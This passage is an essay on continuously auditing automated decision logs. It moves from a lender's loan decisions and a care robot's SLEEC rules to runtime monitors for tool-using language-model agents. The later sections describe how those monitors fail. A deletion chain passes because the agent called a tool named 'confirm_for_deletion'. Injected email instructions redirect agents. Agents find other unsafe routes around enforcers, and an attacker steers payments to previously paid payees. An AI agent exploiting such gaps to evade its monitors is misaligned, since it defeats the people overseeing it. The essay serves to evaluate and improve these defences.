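# Continuous Ethical Auditing of Autonomous Decision Logs

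## What is a decision log, and what does it mean to audit one for ethics?

Banks, social networks, carmakers and software firms now let automated systems make decisions that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, remove a post, brake for a pedestrian or send a payment. As it runs, such a system can keep a decision log, which records in time order what the system observed, decided and did. Auditing the log for ethics means comparing its entries with requirements from morality, law or social custom, for instance that a lender should not treat women worse than men. The audit is continuous when a second program compares them while the system is running.

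Suppose that a lender takes applications for personal loans through a website and lets a program approve or refuse them. One row of its log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 |
| Applicant data | Age 34; monthly income $2,850; existing debt $6,200; postal district 14; requests $9,000 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Recorded reason | Income too low |

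The version number identifies the software that made the decision, so an auditor who sees approvals fall in April can investigate whether the applicants or the program changed. The applicant data include only what the lender chose to store, and this row has no entry for sex or ethnicity. A lender may have decent reasons to leave those out, such as privacy, but Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that auditors who lack this information cannot determine whether a system disadvantages some groups more than others.

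### Monitors, enforcers and constraints

An audit module is a program, separate from the system it checks, that reads decisions and tests them against stated constraints. A monitor is an audit module that reports violations but leaves the decision alone. An enforcer can also block or change the decision. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a companion paper with the same main title, allow for both when they ask whether an organisation has feedback mechanisms that "alert or intervene" when decisions leave a preset range. At the lender, a monitor would email the compliance officer about a suspicious refusal, and the refusal would stand. An enforcer would hold the refusal back and pass the application to a human loan officer. An enforcer can stop a wrongful refusal that a monitor would only report, but its mistakes affect applicants, while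 a monitor's mistakes waste the compliance officer's time.

Either kind of module needs something exact to test. An ethical constraint is a requirement on decisions that somebody has drawn from a moral, legal or social norm and stated precisely enough for a program to check. "Treat applicants fairly" does not qualify. "Every refusal carries a recorded reason" does, and one row is enough to test it. So does "in any month, the approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points", though that one takes many rows and a column for sex. (It is a form of demographic parity, the requirement that two groups receive a favourable decision at nearly the same rate.)

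Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, left the word "principles" out of their definition of the practice because they think somebody has to turn a principle into a norm or standard before anyone can audit against it continuously. Much of the ethical judgement goes into that conversion, before the audit module reads any of the log.

### Before, during and after

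Before an action, the module checks the refusal while it is still a proposal, so an enforcer can intervene. *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018) compares this to a credit card company analysing a charge in real time to accept or deny it. During operation, the module checks each decision seconds or hours after it takes effect, while the system goes on to the next one. The applicant has already been refused, but the lender can still reverse the decision and fix the fault before it affects another thousand people. After the fact, an auditor opens the log at the end of the year or following a complaint, much as crash investigators open a vehicle's recorder. By then, the log mainly helps the auditor establish what happened and who should answer for it.

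Auditing earlier can cause problems. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, an account of an early continuous auditing system, warned that software probes inside a large running system could slow it down. His system therefore began by copying management reports that the company's computers already produced and sending them to a separate workstation. Audit modules inside the company's system were planned for a later stage. He used "real-time monitoring" to mean checks that can interrupt or alter a process, which makes his monitoring closer to the work of an enforcer.

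### Two versions of the lender

Suppose the lender's program comes in two versions. In the first, an employee wrote a rule that approves applicants whose monthly income is at least $3,000 and refuses all others. This is a written rule, a decision rule that a person set down and an auditor can read. In the second, engineers trained a model on 200,000 past loans. Training adjusted the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its output tracked which borrowers had repaid. Any resulting regularity in how the model treats applicants is a learned rule, which is stored in the parameters.

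Both programs could produce exactly the row above. With the first, an auditor can apply the threshold to the income of $2,850 and confirm both the refusal and the reason. The auditor can also object to the threshold before anybody applies for a loan. The second has no written rule to check the refusal against. Its stated reason, "Income too low", is a procedure's summary of a calculation over every input, and may be a poor one. The model might rely on the postal district, which might be a proxy for ethnicity. Some tools estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, but Mökander and colleagues caution that these tools may miss this kind of influence by proxy.

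The second lender probably also has a written rule, such as "approve if the model's score is above 0.7". That rule is easy to check, but the auditor learns very little from checking it, because everything of interest happens when the model computes the score. The auditor has to infer the learned rule from the model's behavior, and how much can be inferred is partly a mathematical question.

An ethics audit also depends on the auditor's access. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its parameters and internal computations. Brackmann notes in *Keeping AI in Check* that auditors sometimes get only the outputs a model returns through a programming interface, and that companies frequently treat training data and development processes as trade secrets. A log alone gives an auditor less than live access to the model. With live access, the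 auditor can submit an invented applicant who is identical to a real one except for the postal district, whereas the log contains only real applicants.

### From account books to algorithms

The idea of a program that continuously audits another program comes from accounting. Auditors traditionally reviewed company accounts in cycles, after the month or year had ended. As accounts moved into databases, Groomer and Murthy (2018, first published in 1989) proposed "embedded audit modules" in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*. These are sections of code inside an application program that continuously capture information of interest to an auditor. Chan and colleagues describe both this arrangement and the alternative, a standalone program that taps the accounting system from outside.

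Vasarhelyi described a system he had developed with Fern Halper of AT&T Bell Laboratories. For a billing operation, it drew figures from existing reports, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back by serious data errors and the total amount billed. It then tested whether the figures were related as they should be. Dollars billed, for example, should equal invoices received, minus those that failed checks, plus or minus the change in invoices held over. A figure beyond its threshold raised an alarm. From experience, he recommended four levels of alarm, from faults in the auditing system itself up to a crisis for top management. Tests that auditors would normally run once a year could run daily, with the auditor called in only for exceptions. He thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the thresholds.

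Some assumptions from this tradition are less reliable when applied to ethics. Chan and colleagues explain that when a continuous audit raises no exception, auditors assume that the company's controls are working. That is reasonable if the list of tests is nearly complete. Accountants have had a long time to work on theirs, but nobody has a comparable list for fairness. Some accounting systems also learn their benchmark from past transactions, assuming that new ones should look like those auditors have already examined. If a lender used to refuse women too often and nobody caught it, a system built that way would treat the same pattern as normal. Even in accounting, continuous auditing spread slowly. In 2018, Chan and colleagues still described its adoption as "nominal", despite projects at several large companies.

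### Ethics-based auditing

Computer scientists have studied how to audit software for reliability since the 1970s, and by 2014 researchers had proposed auditing algorithms for their ethical effects. Mökander and colleagues built on this work by describing ethics-based auditing, a structured process that assesses whether the present or past behaviour of an entity (a person, a department or a technical system) is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They set legal questions aside and treat the audit as something an organisation does beyond complying with the law. A log auditor has less reason to separate legal requirements from ethical ones, since a module can test a statute's requirement in the same way as a company's own promise, provided that someone has stated it precisely.

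They distinguish three kinds of audit:

- **Functionality audits** examine the rationale behind decisions. At the lender, the auditor would ask why income should decide the matter and whether the recorded reasons hold up.
- **Code audits** review the source code. For the written threshold this takes a minute and settles nearly everything about who gets a loan. For the trained model, the code mostly describes how to combine the inputs with the parameters, and its reader learns little about who gets a loan.
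- **Impact audits** investigate the types, severity and prevalence of the effects of a system's outputs. Here the auditor would count who got loans and look at what happened to the people who did not.

Mökander and colleagues want organisations to combine all of these, but a decision log is most directly useful for the impact audit. The less auditors can learn from the code, the more they have to rely on the impact audit.

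They argue for continuous auditing because it is hard to guarantee that a system is free of bias. An audit should therefore aim to show when the system causes harm or departs from what people expect of it, which requires someone to watch its outputs over time. Laboratory tests support only limited conclusions about later behaviour, which depends on data and context. Mökander and Axente add that systems that keep learning may change as they interact with their surroundings, so auditing them requires at least some real-time monitoring of impacts.

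Minkkinen and colleagues make a similar point about one-off audits, since a system that complies at one moment may not comply later. But they acknowledge that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. The trained lender is probably one of these, so the argument from learning applies less to it than to a system that adjusts itself after every loan. The argument still applies somewhat, because a new model version can arrive at any time, and the applicants can change even when the model does not. For example, if a large local employer closes, approvals that were balanced in spring can be unbalanced by autumn.

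Mökander and colleagues hold that auditing requires operational independence. The auditor may be a public body, a contractor or a special unit inside the company, but must work outside the regular chain of command. Minkkinen and colleagues expect continuous auditing to suit internal audit departments best, because it requires constant access to the system. The lender is therefore best placed to read its own log every day, which is awkward given the need for independence.

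Detailed procedures are also scarce. Minkkinen and colleagues judged few existing frameworks directly suitable for continuous auditing. Brackmann reviewed 57 papers and found mostly high-level recommendations and no precise procedure for auditing AI systems continuously. Brackmann proposed a four-phase process to fill this gap, but it has not yet been evaluated.

### The missing agreement on fairness

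Mökander and colleagues list several practical constraints on auditing. Audits cost money, which may burden small companies most. They can also expose applicants' private data. The audited organisation may cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that manipulated its cars' exhaust emissions during tests. Reading live decisions continuously removes the separate test that a cheat could recognise, but the lender still controls what goes into the log.

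No engineering will remove the conceptual constraint that some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. The literature that Mökander and colleagues reviewed contains more than six definitions. For example, suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, that 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and that the lender can tell which. If it approves exactly those people, it satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. But it approves 80% of the men and 50% of the women, which is far from demographic parity, the requirement that both groups be approved at the same rate.

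To restore parity without refusing anyone who would repay, the lender must also lend to 30 women who will default, while still refusing the 20 men who will default. This satisfies both group measures but violates individual fairness, the requirement that similar applicants get similar decisions, because a man and a woman with the same prospects of repayment can get opposite decisions. Only a lender that ignored repayment could satisfy all three definitions. Better prediction would not help, since this lender already predicts perfectly.

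An audit module can test any of these definitions, but it cannot determine which one the lender owes its applicants. Mökander and colleagues accept this. Their kind of audit works with any predefined set of coherent and justifiable principles, and how to rank rival interpretations remains, in their words, "a normative question". An audit can make the choice visible, which they hope will discourage "ethics shopping", where an organisation picks principles to justify what it already does. It may, but a lender could still openly commit to whichever definition it already meets.

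In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the fixed limits set by law and safety, and soft ethics, the choices left open within those limits. They argue that even an explicitly stated ethical requirement may have no single correct interpretation, and that people's expectations differ and change over time. They therefore propose that systems gather and negotiate ethical preferences while running, within the hard limits. Designers now tend to fix these preferences in advance.

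Revising an ethical constraint while a system is in use makes more work for the auditor, because an auditing module can only test a decision against a constraint with definite content. If a lender revised its fairness rule over time, its log would need another column showing which version applied when it refused an applicant.

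## How does an audit module check decisions against written rules?

Once somebody has defined a constraint precisely, checking a decision against it is mostly routine. An audit module captures an event, translates the raw data into true-or-false conditions, applies its rules to those conditions and issues a verdict. It then logs the verdict, warns somebody or intervenes.

One constraint requires every refusal to have a recorded reason. The module copies the row for the lender's 10:42:07 refusal as soon as the loan program writes it, then checks that the program refused the application and that the reason field contains text. Both are true, so the module records a pass and waits for the next row. If the field were blank, it would record a violation.

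Even here, translating the rule into code involves a choice. "See file" and a single full stop are both text, but somebody has to decide whether they count as reasons, and that decision ends up in code that people reviewing the rules may never open.

The ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues designed in 2009 for armed military robots, already had this structure. It sat between the robot's control software and its weapons and checked every lethal action the software proposed. One component turned sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". Another compared these statements with prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war, and with obligations from the mission orders. The robot could fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. Otherwise the governor blocked the action and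 reported which constraint had failed, so that the robot or its commander could plan again.

Arkin's team built the prototype in simulation. They assumed that a robot would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and provide a usable measure of its uncertainty, which they acknowledged was a major assumption. If the robot mistook a civilian for a combatant, the governor could approve an unlawful attack without detecting a violation.

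### Rules with exceptions

A ban on firing near landmarks has no exceptions, but most everyday norms do, and those exceptions have exceptions of their own. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a format for writing such norms down. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer that uses this format. The test case is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre keep to a diet and an exercise programme.

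A SLEEC rule has a default of the form "if this condition holds, then do that", followed by any number of "unless" clauses, each with its own instruction. The rule for training sessions has a default and three exceptions:

- **If** the patient is not exercising, **then** show the next exercise after one minute,
- **unless** the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
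- **unless** the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how the patient wants to go on,
- **unless** the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

The order matters a great deal. Call the default condition C₀ and the exceptions C₁, C₂ and C₃. The enforcer carries out instruction number *i* when C₀ to C*ᵢ* are all true and the next condition is false. It therefore stops at the first exception that does not apply and never reaches the ones below it. Working through the combinations gives this:

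| When the patient stops exercising | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| All repetitions done | Shows the next exercise after one minute |
| Too few repetitions, no encouragement yet | Encourages the patient |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged | Asks on the screen, for example about a longer rest |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, physical problem | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |
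| All repetitions done, physical problem | Shows the next exercise after one minute |

The last row is easy to miss in the English version of the rule. A patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee on the final one gets another exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot can distinguish a patient who lacks motivation from one with a physical problem and does not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software, outside the SLEEC rules. That division is defensible, but an auditor who read only the rule would probably expect the nurse to see an injured patient.

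SLEEC@run.time follows the same steps as the lender's module. A component called the Probe collects readings from the robot. The Condition Processor turns a reading of 27 °C into "the room is too warm", because the rules define too warm as 26 °C or more. The Enforcer evaluates the rules, which the team has translated into an executable mathematical model, and returns an obligation such as "alert the nurse". The Obligation Processor breaks the obligation into tasks, and the Effector passes them to the robot's own software, which gives them priority over its planned tasks. SLEEC@run.time can therefore make the robot do something new as well as block an action. It also keeps logs for people to inspect, and the team can replace the rules while the robot is running.

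One of the nine rules covers a patient who asks for food between meals. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot provides an approved snack and informs the nurse. Otherwise, it explains why the patient cannot eat yet. De Sanctis and colleagues annotate each rule with the principles it serves and the ones it sacrifices. They say that refusing the food protects the patient's health but sacrifices some dignity and autonomy. These annotations do not affect what the robot does, but a later reviewer can dispute them.

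### Executing a rule and having the right rule

De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the rules by interviewing four experts, all academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules. The experts generally judged the rules correct but suggested changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. The study did not include nurses, patients or lawyers, whose views might have been more informative about a rehabilitation centre.

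The experts disagreed about a rule on data. Under this rule, the robot shares a patient's training or medical data with anyone who asks, but refuses and explains why if the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. The team had linked this exception to the patient's autonomy because it depends on consent. One expert objected that the exception reflects a legal requirement. Two others thought it did protect autonomy, but the team sided with the first expert.

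The robot behaves identically on either reading, so no log of its decisions could show which is correct. The reading would matter when somebody wants to change the rule. If the exception exists to respect the patient's wishes, the centre might reasonably let patients agree to looser terms. If it is a legal duty, it belongs to what Floridi calls hard ethics, and neither the patient nor the centre can waive it.

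The team then tested the software on 750 cases. For each case, a program assigned random values to the conditions in the rules and worked out which obligation should follow. The enforcer returned the expected obligation in all 750. Obligations reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never took more than 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that on average, and communication and other processing took most of the rest. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed around 15 milliseconds for a ruleset about as large as the biggest the team took from earlier work. In a separate demonstration on a real humanoid robot, the training rule also triggered the correct actions, although that prototype does not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait.

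De Sanctis and colleagues present the 750 cases as evidence that the system effectively enforces ethical principles. I am wary of that wording because the expected answers came from the same rules the enforcer was running.

The tests show that the software executes its rules accurately and quickly, but not whether the rules are good. A ruleset requiring the robot to withhold snacks from patients with low glucose would also have scored 750 out of 750.

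The 750 cases also don't test perception, because the test program gave the conditions directly to the enforcer instead of using the robot's camera, microphone and smartwatch data. One mealtime rule depends on whether a sleeping patient is in the REM stage, and another on whether the patient is "particularly distressed". The cases provide no evidence that a robot can recognise either condition.

De Sanctis and colleagues define behaviour as acceptable in any state where no rule applies. This assumes that the ruleset is complete, and they acknowledge that theirs may not be. Like the accountants, they assume that all is well if the audit flags nothing, which is no safer an assumption in a rehabilitation centre than at a lender.

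Enforcing a faulty rule correctly can do real damage. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into enforceable rules for customer service agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that searches a database or issues a refund. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

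Structural defects like these affected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. Yu and colleagues found them with simple mechanical checks, such as whether a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it. Other faulty rules are well formed, and their faults appear only in use. To catch these, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over transcripts of agents that had worked without enforcement. One rule in their development set would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs where the agent had completed its task. The lender could likewise run a new rule as a monitor over last year's logged decisions before letting it block anything.

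Better language models may reduce these errors, but the problem is general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified writing specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Many of the others were presumably still valid code, which an enforcer would run without reporting an error.

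### Rules about what happened earlier

The module can check the lender's rule about recorded reasons by reading a single row. The rule that authentication must come before access concerns order, so the module must also track earlier events. A monitor can do this by reading the trace, the sequence of events from one run, but only if the events that the rule mentions were recorded.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on traces that other researchers had published. They fed the recorded tool calls to MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against logical formulas, and compared its verdicts with the labels that came with the recordings. They did not rerun the agents, so the study measures what a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would react to an enforcer.

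They wrote five general rules on one pattern, that a risky type of action requires an earlier approval. The types are destructive actions such as deletions, the disabling of protections, financial transactions, the sending of data to others, and changes to devices or settings. For deletions and other destructive actions the rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time", so the formula means that any destructive action *a* must be approved before it occurs.

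Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to two main collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and the labels record whether the attacker's task succeeded. In STAC, a harmful result comes from a chain of calls that each look innocent. The results were:

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
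| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Three other monitors, one of which uses a mathematically verified algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. As with the care robot, this is good evidence that the software executed the rules correctly.

In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then calls "delete". Searching and reading match none of the risky types, so Kekatos and colleagues drop them, which leaves an approval followed by a destructive action. Because the approval came first, MonPoly reports no violation. In another chain, the agent sends data out and the log contains no approval, so MonPoly reports a violation.

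The monitor flagged nothing in the deletion case, which means it missed an attack, since STAC consists entirely of attacks. It accepted the agent's call to a tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval. Nothing in the reduced trace shows that a person agreed to the deletion, or even that the confirmation concerned the same record.

AgentDojo's traces contained even less. None of its 6,899 recorded runs includes an explicit approval, because the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The condition "without earlier approval" is therefore true of every action, so a rule against payments without approval prohibits every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

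In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because attackers and legitimate customers both want the agent to move money.

The collections also can't be used to test time limits, such as a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, because they record the order of calls but not their times. Kekatos and colleagues wrote small logs of their own to show that MonPoly can handle such rules. It accepted an export of data 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action 48 hours after consent. This test shows that the formulas can express time limits, but it doesn't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

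Approvals are not inherently hard to record. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent talks with the user and must ask before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs, compared with 0.6% in STAC. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well the rules would detect them.

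At a false alarm rate of 29.3%, the five rules are unsuitable for blocking actions automatically. Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, that 100 of them are successful attacks and that the benchmark's rates carry over. The monitor would flag about 70 attacks and more than 29,000 harmless runs, or roughly one real attack in every 420 flags. Kekatos and colleagues call the general rules "a triage filter, not a gate", and on these numbers even the people doing the triage would have a lot of reading to do. (The estimate rests on only 123 harmless runs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22.0% to 37.8%.)

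Timing also limits what an enforcer could have prevented. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. No rule fired in the remaining attacks. Some harms are in the wording of a message rather than the sequence of calls, and detecting them requires a different kind of audit.

### What a better log would contain

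More specific rules raise fewer false alarms when the trace contains the relevant facts. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on financial transactions with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the customer's earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs (44.0%) to 6 (24.0%), while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Such a rule is only as reliable as the account data it checks, since an attacker who can write to that data may be able to make an unknown payee look familiar.

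The translation step caused errors here too. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by looking for words in their names. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval and so matched unrelated tools in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. It also misread some tools that only look things up as approvals or financial actions. The formula for the rules stayed the same throughout, but correcting these errors raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. With other plausible ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

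To make such guesswork unnecessary, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in an agent's log carry twelve fields. If the lender used an agent to manage its files, the entry for a deletion might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2 June, 15:20:11 |
| Actor | Records agent |
| Tool | File manager |
| Action | Delete |
| Object | Application 5531 |
| Recipient | None |
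| Source | Request from a loan officer |
| Approval ID | Approval 88, for application 5531 |
| Session ID | Session 204 |
| State before | File present |
| State after | File deleted |
| Trust domain | Internal staff system |

With this entry, a monitor could look up approval 88 and check that it covers application 5531, came before the deletion and had not expired. The existing collections include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. They lack the time, the approval ID, the session ID, both states and the trust domain, which indicates how much the monitor should trust the data's origin.

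Kekatos and colleagues argue that these fields take little effort to record, because the software that runs the agent already has the information when it calls a tool. They add that the fields alone are not enough, because the approval column will stay empty if the agent never pauses to let anyone approve an action. The lender's logging therefore depends partly on how its staff and agents work together.

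### Conforming to the rules and avoiding harm

Other tools enforce rules while an agent is running. In AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an intervention. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer the agent is about to make, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the intervention is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

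Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of risky code executions. With AgentSpec, simulated household robots carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the ten categories tested. Without it, they carried out 78.57% of the instructions in the category for breaking and dropping things. AgentSpec also lowered the share of safe tasks the robots completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds.

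The zeros come from rules that the researchers wrote by hand from the descriptions of the risks in the test collections. One rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. It prevented 96 of the hazardous scenarios by itself, but that is weak evidence of how well such rules would work against hazards that nobody had described beforehand.

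When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules instead, some were too broad and others too narrow. Given a vague instruction about unsafe pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even for houseplants. For code, it sometimes wrote rules that protected only the files named in its examples. The rules still detected 87.26% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen.

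*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against rules about the sequence of actions before the call runs. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent about an order. The rule requires that the agent has already looked up the customer by email, that the lookup succeeded, and that the order exists and belongs to this customer. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace so far and uses a logic solver to determine whether the extended trace can still comply with the rules. If it cannot, the language model has to generate a different call. Agent-C can also query the shop's database, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

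Agents with Agent-C conformed to the policy in 100% of the tests. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. Agents using those rules with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, conformed in 82.27% of cases on average. Agents with no safeguards conformed in 37.79%. Agent-C's developers ran this comparison on policies about order and database state that suit their system, so it is weak evidence about how AgentSpec performs on the household hazards for which Wang and colleagues used it.

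Agent-C's 100% is not comparable with the 70.1% from the replay study, so it doesn't show that Agent-C is the better detector. Agent-C's score measures conformance with the rules it was given. An enforcer that reliably blocks every violation will score 100% whatever the rules require, and any agent would score 100% if there were no rules. The replay study's figure is the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that its five rules detected. The benchmark's designers had defined a successful attack independently of those rules, so the rules could miss attacks, and they missed 29.9% of the successful ones.

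Kamath and colleagues report a harm rate of 0% with Agent-C. For each adversarial test, they listed malicious actions and counted harm when the agent completed them and also broke the policy. Under that definition, an agent that never breaks the policy cannot cause harm, so the 0% follows from the 100% compliance rate and is not separate evidence. The definition also excludes harmful actions that the policy permits.

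Yu and colleagues enforced a rule that an agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. In 288 attack runs, the agent never paid the attacker's account. But in 8 of them, it followed the attacker's instruction to make a payment and sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed these payments even though the user had not asked for them. It also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself.

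Conformance also doesn't show whether the agent completed its task. With the strongest model that Kamath and colleagues tested, agents under Agent-C completed 80.46% of the ordinary retail tasks and 43.54% of the airline tasks while following the policy. These rates were slightly higher than without Agent-C, perhaps because when Agent-C rejects a forbidden call, it steers the model toward a permitted one. Dantas and colleagues describe a case in which an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. That result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

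If the module reported that every refusal had a recorded reason, that would be a conformance result, and the lender could still have refused applicants unfairly all year. To find out whether its rules catch wrongful refusals, the lender would need people to judge a sample of applications without seeing the module's verdicts. It could then count how many of the refusals these reviewers judged wrongful had been flagged by the module, and how many of those they judged acceptable.

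## Which violations can a log reveal, and which can it not?

The lender's audit module can miss a wrongful refusal if a rule is faulty or the log is missing a column. Even with perfect rules and a complete log, the module would miss some breaches, because no finite list of decisions could prove them.

### Proof from a finite log

The lender's rule that every refusal must carry a recorded reason is a safety property. Such a property requires that something never happens, whether or not it is dangerous, so a finite trace can prove a breach. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a safety property as one for which every infinite trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A log that contains one refusal with an empty reason field is such a beginning, because filling in every later field would not undo the breach.

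A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, so whatever the trace contains so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. Suppose the lender promises that every refused applicant will eventually get a review from a human loan officer. If an applicant refused in March is still waiting in December, the auditor cannot call the promise broken, because the lender might hold the review in January. The same reasoning applies after ten years, so the log would never prove a breach even if the lender ignored every refused applicant.

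A lender's log is unfinished on any given day, even though no lender operates forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore keeps infinite traces in its theory and treats the log so far as the beginning of one. A monitor returns "true" if every continuation would satisfy the property, "false" if none would, and "?" if the answer depends on what happens next.

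A deadline gets the auditor out of this difficulty. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR?*, translated parts of the EU's data protection regulation into formulas for MonPoly, the log checker from the agent study. One formula gives a company 30 days to answer a person who asks to see their data. The lender's promise can take the same form:

refused(a) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] reviewed(a)

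If the lender refuses application 5531 on 2 June, the verdict on that application starts as "?". A review on 20 June would show that the lender kept the promise. If the log reaches 3 July without a review, the lender has broken it. The module needs trustworthy timestamps, including a later entry or clock signal to show that the 30 days have passed.

The new wording also changes what the lender owes. A review on day 31 is now a violation, though it wasn't under the old promise, and somebody has to decide that 30 days is the right limit. These are small drawbacks, since the old promise gave an applicant nothing to enforce.

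### Monitorable properties

A property is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. Three promises show how this works:

| Promise | Could a log prove it broken? | Could a log prove it kept? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal carries a reason | Yes | No | Yes |
| This one applicant eventually gets a review | No | Yes | Yes |
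| Every refused applicant eventually gets a review | No | No | No |

A single review shows that the lender kept its promise to one applicant, but not that it will keep its promise to all of them, because it may refuse someone else tomorrow and never review that case. For much the same reason, Bollig classifies requirements that something happen infinitely often as non-monitorable.

Monitorability is a weak guarantee because it only means that a verdict always remains possible. If the lender records a reason for every refusal, the module's verdict on that rule will stay "?" for as long as the lender is in business. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) makes the general point that a finite run can show that a program has violated a safety property but usually cannot show that the program satisfies it. An auditor should therefore take a report of "no violations" to mean that the module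 has found none so far.

Many promises mix the two kinds of property. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of a classic result that every property of single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The lender, for example, might promise to keep each refused applicant's file until the review, and to hold the review. A log could prove that the lender deleted a file too early, but not that it will never hold the review. An auditor can monitor whether the files are kept and ask for a deadline for the review.

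### Comparing applicants

Each of these promises concerns a single trace, but fairness often requires comparing traces. If we treat each application as a short trace, with the applicant's data followed by a decision, then "similar applicants get similar decisions" is a requirement on pairs of traces, and no single trace can violate it. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties.

Hyperproperties, which are requirements on how traces relate to each other, can take a lot of memory and time to check. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) points out that a naive monitor stores every trace and compares each new one with all of them, so it needs more of both as the log grows. Some requirements need less storage. If a lender must show every applicant the same notice, the monitor can keep the first applicant's notice and compare all later ones with it.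 But if applicants with the same finances must get the same decision, the monitor has to store the decision for every combination of finances it has seen.

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont for the harder case in which applicants are similar but not identical. The auditor sets two limits, ε for the distance between applicants and δ for the distance between decisions. A model D treats applicants x and x′ consistently if

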